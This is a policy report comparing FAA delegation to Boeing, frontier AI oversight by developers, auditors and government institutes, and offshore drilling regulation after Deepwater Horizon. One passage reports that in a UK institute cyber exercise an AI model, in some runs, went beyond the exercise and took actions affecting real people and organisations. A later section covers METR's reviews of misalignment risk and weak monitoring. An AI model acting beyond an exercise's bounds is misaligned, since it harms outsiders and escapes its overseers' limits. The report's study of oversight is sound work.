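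By one count, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, of whom 24 were engineers and only six were senior engineers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, or roughly 33 for each employee in the FAA office and 63 for each engineer there. The Department of Transportation's inspector general counted 42 employees in the office, including 23 engineers and three inspectors. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and some of these staff were new engineers with little certification experience.

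These ratios overstate the imbalance on the MAX itself, because the unit covered all of Boeing's airliners and because FAA test pilots and training specialists worked in other offices. They also can't be compared directly with GAO's 1992 count of 11 designees for each FAA engineer or test pilot, which covered only people working on new airliner designs. Even so, six senior engineers could not have closely followed the work of 1,500 people.

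### What a larger budget would have changed

More money would have helped most with expertise. The international reviewers thought the office might have too few engineers, and that the engineers assessing the MAX might have been too little involved to have the insight to judge it. This is the loss of practice that critics of weakened regulators describe. The reviewers believed that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have required a formal paper on its unusual use of the stabilizer. That paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

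Extra engineers at the FAA would still have needed better information. According to the reviewers, the agency's specialists could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. An experienced engineer with enough time might have asked, but a rule requiring Boeing to report its simulator result would have cost much less than a larger staff and would not have depended on someone thinking to ask.

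More staff would not necessarily have fixed communication within the FAA either. Its test pilots knew about the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the other offices. The House committee thought such lapses happened partly because no single authority was in charge of the whole certification.

A larger budget would have helped least with FAA managers overruling their own engineers. Fragments from a failing engine could cut the cable that controls the MAX's rudder, and the FAA had warned Boeing in 1997 that new engines on a future 737 would require a new review of this danger. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, opposed accepting the MAX's design unchanged. The agency had the expertise and used it, but a senior manager let the design stand. The rudder cable played no part in either crash.

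Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee about a similar case on the Boeing 787. He said a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in steel to contain a fire. Managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which decided against it. The FAA grounded the 787 in January 2013, after two battery incidents within weeks, and then required a steel container.

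A shortage of staff and deference to Boeing may have combined in another dispute. Boeing stopped fitting copper foil that protected the 787's wings from lightning, and on February 22, 2019, the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change because it could make a fuel fire more likely. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. That June an FAA employee complained in a memo that managers were leaving the safety assessment to Boeing simply because the agency could not "support the airplane delivery schedule". If he was right, this closely matches the critics' argument, since Boeing got the work because the FAA could not do it fast enough.

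The law explains less than the other causes, because the FAA approved the MAX more than a year before the 2018 act made it harder for the agency to make findings itself instead of delegating them. Boeing did have a voice in the 2012 push for more delegation, since one of the two chairs of the joint FAA-industry committee was a Boeing employee who advised the company's ODA.

In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 52 percent of respondents did not think the agency devoted enough people and resources to safety. Among respondents in aircraft certification, 56 percent thought outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and people with grievances may have been more likely to do so.

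The House committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The international review supports the report's account of MCAS and of the FAA's limited staff, but it did not judge whether delegation was desirable in general. The review's chairman praised the safety record of American certification.

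Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, also criticized the FAA's leaders. They concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was recertifying the MAX, and that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

### The FAA takes back the final certificate

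The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The grounding lasted 20 months. On November 26, 2019, the agency stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, the approvals that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. On February 15, 2022, it did the same for the 787 because of production faults.

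FAA managers thought unit members were most likely to face pressure at this final inspection, because Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without the certificate. When the unit did the inspections, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time, and its delivery schedule might leave too little time for a proper check. The FAA made Boeing schedule inspections in advance.

By August 2023 FAA staff had carried out more than 900 of these inspections. An agency can therefore take back some of the work it has given away, contrary to the most pessimistic version of the critics' argument. But factory inspectors already know how to examine a finished aircraft. To take back the safety assessment of flight-control software, the FAA would need the kind of engineers it had struggled to find since the 1980s.

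#### The controls in the 2020 law

Congress dealt with the design failures in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Several provisions answer specific problems on the MAX:

- **Disclosure:** Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots.
- **Pilots' reactions:** The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features of an airliner.
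- **Choice of unit members:** The FAA must approve new members of the units that certify airliner designs, a power it had largely given up under ODA.
- **Interference:** The FAA must eliminate or minimise companies' interference with unit members.

The law also funded more certification staff, but most of these controls concern information and independence. They would have been relevant to the MAX even if the FAA's Boeing office had been much larger. Their effect still depends on people who can recognise a dangerous assumption once a manufacturer discloses it.

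Two months later, the department's inspector general concluded that "much work remains" on the FAA's certification and delegation processes (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA still had too few engineers and had not yet put in place thorough oversight of Boeing's unit members, according to *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (Insurance Journal, 2021).

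#### Reporting interference

The rule on interference took a long time to work. The FAA issued its instructions in September 2022, and Boeing published a revised procedures manual in June 2023. Boeing had taken almost six months on average to report allegations of undue pressure before the revision, but reported them within seven days afterwards, according to the DOT inspector general's audit, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024).

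Boeing's reports often lacked the details the FAA needed to judge whether the company had investigated properly. The FAA had closed only 14 of 34 allegations, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. The auditors blamed the delays on missing information and repeated changes to the FAA's procedures, not on a lack of reviewers. One change added a second layer of review and extended the agency's deadline from 30 days to 75.

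A unit member who reports pressure and waits a year for an answer may not report it again, so the number of allegations is a poor measure of how much pressure exists. A rise could mean that Boeing's managers are interfering more, or that employees trust the new system enough to use it.

The law also required a panel of outside experts, which reported in February 2024. The panel examined Boeing's safety culture and its safety management system, a company-wide process for finding hazards and reducing risks before they cause an accident. Boeing had promised such a system in its 2015 settlement and introduced it around the end of 2020. Some employees told the panel that the system should run alongside the company's existing safety processes without disturbing them.

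DOT OIG found the same separation in the factories, where faults recorded in Boeing's quality system did not reach its new safety management system. The FAA had formally audited the safety management system only once, in June 2021, and had found no violations.

### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that other versions of the aircraft use as an exit. At Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, workers had opened the plug so that damaged rivets nearby could be replaced. A photograph taken after they closed it shows retaining bolts missing from three visible places.

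Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Only FAA employees could issue certificates for the MAX at that time, so the agency must have certified this aircraft. Taking the final inspection away from Boeing had not been enough to catch the fault. An inspector had little chance of noticing that bolts were missing behind the wall of a finished cabin, though someone on the factory floor on the right day might have seen it.

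The failure is therefore not evidence that delegation made the aircraft unsafe, though the FAA still relied on Boeing to control its production line. Boeing's finance chief acknowledged afterwards that "for years, we prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory". The FAA temporarily grounded some MAXs, gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan and refused to let it increase 737 production until quality improved.

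The accident also interrupted a plan to return the certificates. In August 2023 FAA officials had begun a request to let Boeing issue them again for both aircraft. The official who drafted it said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. DOT OIG analysed that official's data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had instead risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, a total increase of nearly three problems per inspection. Stricter inspectors could explain part of the rise, but the data did not support the claim of improvement. The FAA had done only three 787 inspections.

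The managers behind the request also did not know that colleagues were investigating allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. The FAA told the auditors it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them. Senior officials had not approved the request when the door plug failed.

### More than 300 audits

FAA policy required at least 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and inspectors carried out more than 300. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General nevertheless concluded in October 2024 that the agency's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective. The number of audits was therefore not the main weakness.

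Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors largely chose what to examine based on their own experience and what was happening in the factory that day. They seldom visited outside the first shift on weekdays, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. They had no complete record of which processes their colleagues had already checked. Boeing had data showing which areas and shifts at its 787 assembly plant produced work that had to be redone, but inspectors did not ask for it when they assessed the plant's risks.

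The inspectors also rarely connected one fault with another. They found 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory over three years and classified only three as systemic. One fault they classified as isolated concerned work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. Boeing has to look for the underlying cause only when inspectors classify a fault as systemic.

The clearest evidence comes from the 787's fuselage. Boeing requires its suppliers to inspect parts from their first production run, to prove that the process can make them correctly. Only one of the seven fuselage sections had a completed first-run inspection, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not perform this inspection until the 534th section it made. The FAA did not require its inspectors to look at the inspection records, and neither the agency nor Boeing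 had realised that most were incomplete or missing.

Seven sections are too few to prove that the missing inspections caused the errors. Still, the rework and delays cost more than $5.8 billion, so Boeing had a strong financial reason to find the faults early, and it did not. This weakens the argument that close public oversight is unnecessary because manufacturers have an interest in selling sound aircraft.

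Gujarat's pollution inspectors also achieved little by making more visits when those visits were badly targeted. The FAA could fix several of its problems with better records and clearer rules, though covering night shifts and a large network of suppliers would probably take more people. Boeing has more than 700 primary suppliers, and the agency had no list of the companies that supply them. The FAA also relied heavily on Boeing to report its own violations. The company disclosed about 63 percent of the nearly 1,100 recorded in the three years.

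DOT OIG made 16 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. One was to set specific, measurable criteria that Boeing must meet before issuing certificates again.

### Alternating weeks

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September it let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced on July 17 that Boeing could issue all airworthiness certificates for both models from July 20. The agency said that over eight months, production quality findings had been comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own.

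This was a better test than the one the FAA used in 2023. Aircraft came from the same factories in both sets of weeks, so any general change in production quality should have affected both equally. If Boeing's unit members had been ignoring faults to speed up deliveries, they should have recorded fewer.

The comparison has limits. Boeing knew that the FAA was watching and would return its authority only if the results were good, so unit members may have been under less pressure than usual. The announcement did not give the number of aircraft inspected, the number of faults found or the difference that the FAA would have considered too large. The comparison also cannot rule out faults that both groups missed, and FAA staff had failed to catch the door plug fault.

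The FAA could keep testing Boeing's unit by reinspecting a random sample of aircraft before delivery, without telling the unit in advance which ones. Engineering colleges used repeat checks like these to expose false pollution readings in Gujarat. If FAA inspectors found many faults in aircraft that unit members had passed, the agency could take back the authority to issue certificates, as it did in 2019.

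The FAA also said that its inspectors could now spend more time finding risks earlier in production, where it thinks inspectors have the most effect. The door plug case supports this, since workers left out the bolts long before the final inspection. The change also fits DOT OIG's complaint that the agency examined too little of what happens in the factories. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the FAA gave efficiency as its reason for delegating. It did not say that it lacked the staff to keep doing the work itself.

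The FAA is also short of staff elsewhere. In a February 2026 audit of the FAA's oversight of United Airlines, the inspector general highlighted vacant posts and remote inspections. Different parts of the FAA oversee airlines and manufacturers, so these vacancies do not show that the agency let Boeing issue certificates again in order to save labour. But they make it important to know whether FAA staff spend the hours freed at Boeing on the factory floor, as the agency promised.

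## Artificial intelligence since 2023: oversight built on the developers' own testing

The FAA gave Boeing work that government engineers had once done, but in artificial intelligence officials had no such work to hand over. Developers were already testing their own models when Britain and the United States announced the first government testing institutes in November 2023, and no US law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Staff cuts therefore can't explain how oversight came to rely on developers' own testing. It remains unclear whether an agency that was always too small leaves the public as dependent on firms as one that has lost its staff.

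Developers do this testing because they want to, because customers and the public expect it, and more recently because some states require them to publish a plan for it. Most of it is neither delegation nor self-certification in the legal sense, because no American regulator granted the developers authority or has to accept their results.

### Who tests a frontier model

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, do most of the testing of those models under safety frameworks they write. For example, a framework might list help with biological weapons as a danger. Before release, the company's staff measure how much the model would help someone without scientific training. If the score exceeds a threshold set in the framework, the company adds safeguards or delays the release. The company chooses which dangers to test for, how to test for them and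 where to set the threshold, and its staff decide whether the model has exceeded it.

Some developers also give outside evaluators access, including the nonprofit METR. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

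Many evaluators are also so small that they depend financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*. A METR investigation of an attack by OpenAI's systems on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI paid for them. Few nonprofits could afford a similar inquiry into a company that refused to pay, though the payment doesn't show that OpenAI influenced the findings.

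Government institutes are the third kind of tester. The American one is the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that the government can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

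This is better access than most outsiders get, but the agreements are voluntary. The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of their depth, as the FAA's 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers showed.

### Budgets and powers

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, put CAISI's budget for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI plan. IFP put the cost of each technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them, with nothing left for computing.

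The shortfall for testing alone is smaller, because the $84 million also covers work such as representing the United States in international standards bodies. IFP allotted $38.3 million, before overheads, to developing evaluations and standards, monitoring the field and running the tests, which is still two and a half times the centre's entire budget. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre would cost.

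Comparing the centre with its British and European counterparts separates money from legal power. The staff figures for both counterparts date from 2025.

| | United States: CAISI | Britain: AI Security Institute | European Union: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80 million a year and more than 100 technical staff | More than 125 staff, many of them working on policy, law or research funding |
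| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand documents and access to a model |
| Penalties | None | None | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same for a large government as for a small one.

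The British government has funded testing whose results the public can read. On August 4, 2026, the institute reported on a cybersecurity exercise in which it asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, so the government's test exposed outsiders to harm. But a public body also discovered the behaviour and published it, and Anthropic followed with its own analysis in October.

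The EU's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, and since August 2026 it has been able to seek fines. It still needs people who can judge what developers send it. The European think tank interface has urged the office and EU member states to fund a market of outside assessors and to consider expanding governments' own ability to evaluate models.

Britain's institute has about eight times the funding appropriated for CAISI, its American counterpart, yet developers still do most of the testing of the models it examines. More money would let CAISI repeat more of the developers' tests, but it would probably not end its reliance on developers, just as fees from manufacturers did not end the European aviation regulator's reliance on manufacturers.

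### A small agency loses its leaders

American oversight capacity was already low and shrank in 2026. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the centre had no permanent head, had lost other staff and had stopped publishing its research. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move there.

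In September President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The administration has not explained how it will monitor them. The agency suffered losses before the government placed more trust in firms, which fits the critics' argument. But the companies had been policing themselves for years, and a White House that prefers voluntary oversight may have had little interest in a strong testing agency from the start. Some observers think a closer tie to the White House could bring the centre more money and prominence, while others fear officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

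OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests it does not simply want weak oversight. A respected federal tester could reassure the company's customers and might weaken the case for separate state rules.

Some federal testing has moved out of public view. A June 2026 executive order told national security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that this leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework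 in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government may therefore know more about these models than one would expect from CAISI's budget, but outsiders cannot tell how well it checks them.

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that build on the developers' frameworks. Dunne (2026), of George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, says the laws appear coordinated and share definitions. California's law places its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have yearly revenue above $500 million.

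| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Safety framework | Developer writes, publishes and follows it | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
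| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Third-party audit | Not required, but developers must disclose how they use outside assessors | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |

The laws leave the most important judgments to the developers, who choose the tests, the score that counts as dangerous and the safeguards that are sufficient. No official has to approve the framework before the company relies on it. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model of enforced self-regulation, by contrast, an agency could send back a firm's rules if they were too weak.

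Akerman, a law firm, noted before the Illinois law took effect that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company the state classes as large. The fine therefore deters little unless the company also fears for its reputation.

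The Illinois audit is meant to close this gap. The auditor must have suitable expertise and no specified conflicts of interest. It identifies serious departures from the law and may recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to give the full report to the state and publish a summary and a redacted version, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The auditor should notice if a company promised to test every model for cyberattack skills and skipped one. If the company set its danger threshold so high that no model could reach it, the auditor could suggest a lower one but not impose it.

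New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement. It was dropped after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Regulatory capture explains that outcome better than a staff shortage does, because private auditors would have done most of the work for the state.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a respectable case that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how federal officials have opposed even state disclosure requirements because they fear that regulation will slow AI development.

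### What METR could and could not establish

A review by METR shows how much an outside evaluator can check with a developer's permission. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk, as of July, of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

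Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. A safety case that rests on limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable.

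The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the company had left out of the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

But the internal report was also their only evidence. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether that evidence was complete. A bank examiner who reads an internal auditor's report but not the loan files is in much the same position.

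Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made some minor changes in response to its comments during the company's publication review but changed none of their conclusions. Their published criticism is sharp enough to suggest that the veto didn't silence them. A less established evaluator might have been more cautious, especially one hoping for further access.

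#### More access, and a different kind of answer

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said evaluators should be expert and independent, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The October reviewers had started work under the earlier terms.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other confidential data. It examined the risk that AI systems would speed up AI research so much that safety work could not keep pace. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that models in use in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

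The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure reliably, so "about two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

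Deep access therefore let METR correct an impression left by Anthropic's public statement. Readers still could not check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic could redact any confidential information, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic also chose its evaluator, and no American law would stop it from ending the arrangement.

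### Private regulators, assurance levels and verified claims

Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The proposals differ over who would set the standards and who would check the auditors.

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed one of the earliest designs for private regulation of AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the result it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would measure their results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

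Clark and Hadfield argued that governments lacked the expertise and speed to regulate AI directly, and that a market of private regulators could attract the necessary talent and investment. Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories could when they hired their own auditors. The government is supposed to prevent this by measuring results. It could count car accidents every month, but it would have no data on a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

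California has adopted part of the idea. Its SB 813 requires a state agency to develop standards for independent verification organisations, and the state is to begin certifying these organisations by 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Unlike Clark and Hadfield's plan, neither law requires developers to submit to a private regulator.

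Brundage and colleagues concentrate on how much confidence an audit deserves. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the whole company instead of a single model. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
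- **Levels 3 and 4** are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The scale makes it harder for a company to pass off a light review as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that current audits cannot rule out serious deception by the company. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from the industry, and they call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, so they would gain from greater demand for audits.

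Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue for a larger government role in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation. They defend California's approach, in which developers design their own safeguards and public bodies verify the developers' claims, because the companies hold much of the expertise. They also want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the network of outside assessors. Like Ayres and Braithwaite's design, this works only if the government can do its share of the checking.

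The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is more cautious. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An audit can make matters worse if it covers only a small part of a system and the company then advertises the whole system as audited.

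The Federation of American Scientists suggests having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's classified assessments. These centres don't rely on AI developers for money, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff.

### Where the comparison with finance and aviation breaks down

Supporters of AI audits often take financial accounting as their model. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show auditors sensitive information under controlled terms. They also want an "auditor of auditors" based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee auditors of listed companies. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's collapse as proof that auditors have a reputation to lose. But Andersen collapsed after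 it had approved Enron's accounts, so the damage to its reputation came too late to protect investors.

Aviation is more a warning than a model for AI oversight. Brundage and colleagues write that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries, and the 737 MAX is an example. However, private checkers in both aviation and accounting apply detailed rules that someone else wrote.

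AI has no comparable rules. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but the only widely recognised American framework for AI risk is voluntary, and the government, which published it in 2023, is now revising it, according to the Transparency Coalition. Evaluators also do not agree on how to measure the main dangers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two competent AI evaluators may get different answers because one found a better way to prompt the model, whereas Gujarat's colleges could just repeat a pollution reading.

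AI systems also change faster than airliners. The FAA takes about five years to certify an airliner design, which may then fly for decades. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A yearly audit could describe a model that the company has already replaced. They recommend continuous automated monitoring, with fresh reviews after major releases or serious incidents, which would require more work from auditors than an annual visit.

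Those auditors are scarce. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay its senior researchers more than the ordinary federal salary scale allows to compete with industry. The field is also small. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had joined the California office that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group had joined OpenAI.

Whether a government has lost its capacity to oversee an industry or never had enough, the public depends on information that the government can't check well. The biggest difference is the supply of experts. When the FAA took back the final inspection of new 737 MAXs in 2019, it already had experienced inspectors to send. A government that decided to test every frontier model itself would have few former examiners to call on and would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it would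 be checking.

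## Rebuilding inspection expertise: what past attempts needed

Since 2010, three regulators have tried to build expertise they had lost or never had. The US government replaced its offshore drilling agency after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the FAA set out to strengthen its certification staff after the 737 MAX crashes, and England created a regulator for tall residential buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire. All three struggled to hire enough experienced people, and the two American agencies also struggled to keep them.

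### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill blamed the loss of the rig on a series of mistakes and "an overall failure of management". In a passage reproduced in Landowner Law's *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011), it also criticised the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, for leaving many critical decisions to companies without reviewing them. No rule required a negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The crew ran one anyway and misread the result, which contributed to the blowout.

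The agency also relied on the industry for its rules. Most federal requirements for offshore drilling come from standards written by private bodies such as the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021). Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reported that the commission thought API could not reliably set standards while it was also the industry's main lobbyist. API replied that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry. The agency's lack of expertise and API's years of opposition to stricter rules could both explain why the government relied on industry standards.

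The agency had only about 67 inspectors to enforce these rules in fiscal year 2010, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2014). It had no formal training programme or certification exam for them, and almost half of the inspectors who answered an official survey that year said they had not had enough training.

#### Money, pay and hiring

The Interior Department abolished the old agency in June 2010. In October 2011 it gave leasing to one new bureau and inspections to another, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The safety bureau's budget then doubled, to roughly $200 million a year by 2020. Inspection fees, other charges and part of the rent from offshore leases provided about $69 million of that.

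The bureau had to compete with oil companies for staff. In 2012 petroleum engineers earned an average of $161,050 in the private sector and $96,920 in the federal government. Congress allowed a 25 percent increase in basic pay for engineers, geologists and geophysicists in the Gulf of Mexico region. For 2015 and 2016 the government's personnel office approved increases of up to 35 percent for key oil and gas staff in 11 states. At the 2012 averages, a 35 percent increase would have raised a federal engineer's pay to about $131,000, almost a fifth less than in the private sector.

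The old agency hired only six inspectors in fiscal year 2010, but it and the new bureau hired 49 over the next two years. In late 2012 and early 2013 the bureau took an average of 182 days to hire an inspector, against a government target of 80. Applicants often found other work in the meantime. About 10 percent of the bureau's inspectors left in 2012, and much of the hiring only replaced them. The bureau had around 120 inspectors by 2019, 80 percent more than in 2010.

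Nobody knows how much the higher pay helped, because the Interior Department never evaluated it. Officials also credited a downturn in the oil industry, which left companies with fewer jobs to offer. GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) analyzed records of about 29,000 federal employees in similar jobs and found that each additional $1,000 in annual pay was associated with 2 percent lower odds of leaving. If this relationship is causal, a $10,000 raise would cut yearly departures from 10 percent of staff to about 8.3 percent.

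GAO also found that staff were more likely to leave when the oil and gas market was growing. An offshore regulator may therefore lose its experts just as companies begin to drill more wells.

#### Training and results

Training took years to organise. The department announced a training centre in 2011, but the bureau decided in 2013 not to build it and hired contractors to teach courses instead. The bureau created four levels of inspector and expected trainees to reach the second within two years. By 2019 almost 90 percent had reached the third or fourth. But a consultant's review in 2018 found that supervisors often certified inspectors at their own discretion, without a consistent standard. Inspectors did not have to requalify.

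The National Academies' figures show how the bureau's work changed:

| Inspections in the year | 2009 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling and other well operations | 947 | 1,391 |
| Production facilities | 4,840 | 3,856 |
| Pipelines | 100 | 7,303 |

The number of rigs and platforms fell over this period, so inspectors could give more attention to each one. Pipeline inspections rose, but GAO later found that the bureau still lacked a strong inspection programme for working pipelines, according to Biz New Orleans' *Report Criticizes Offshore Oil and Gas Environmental Agency*.

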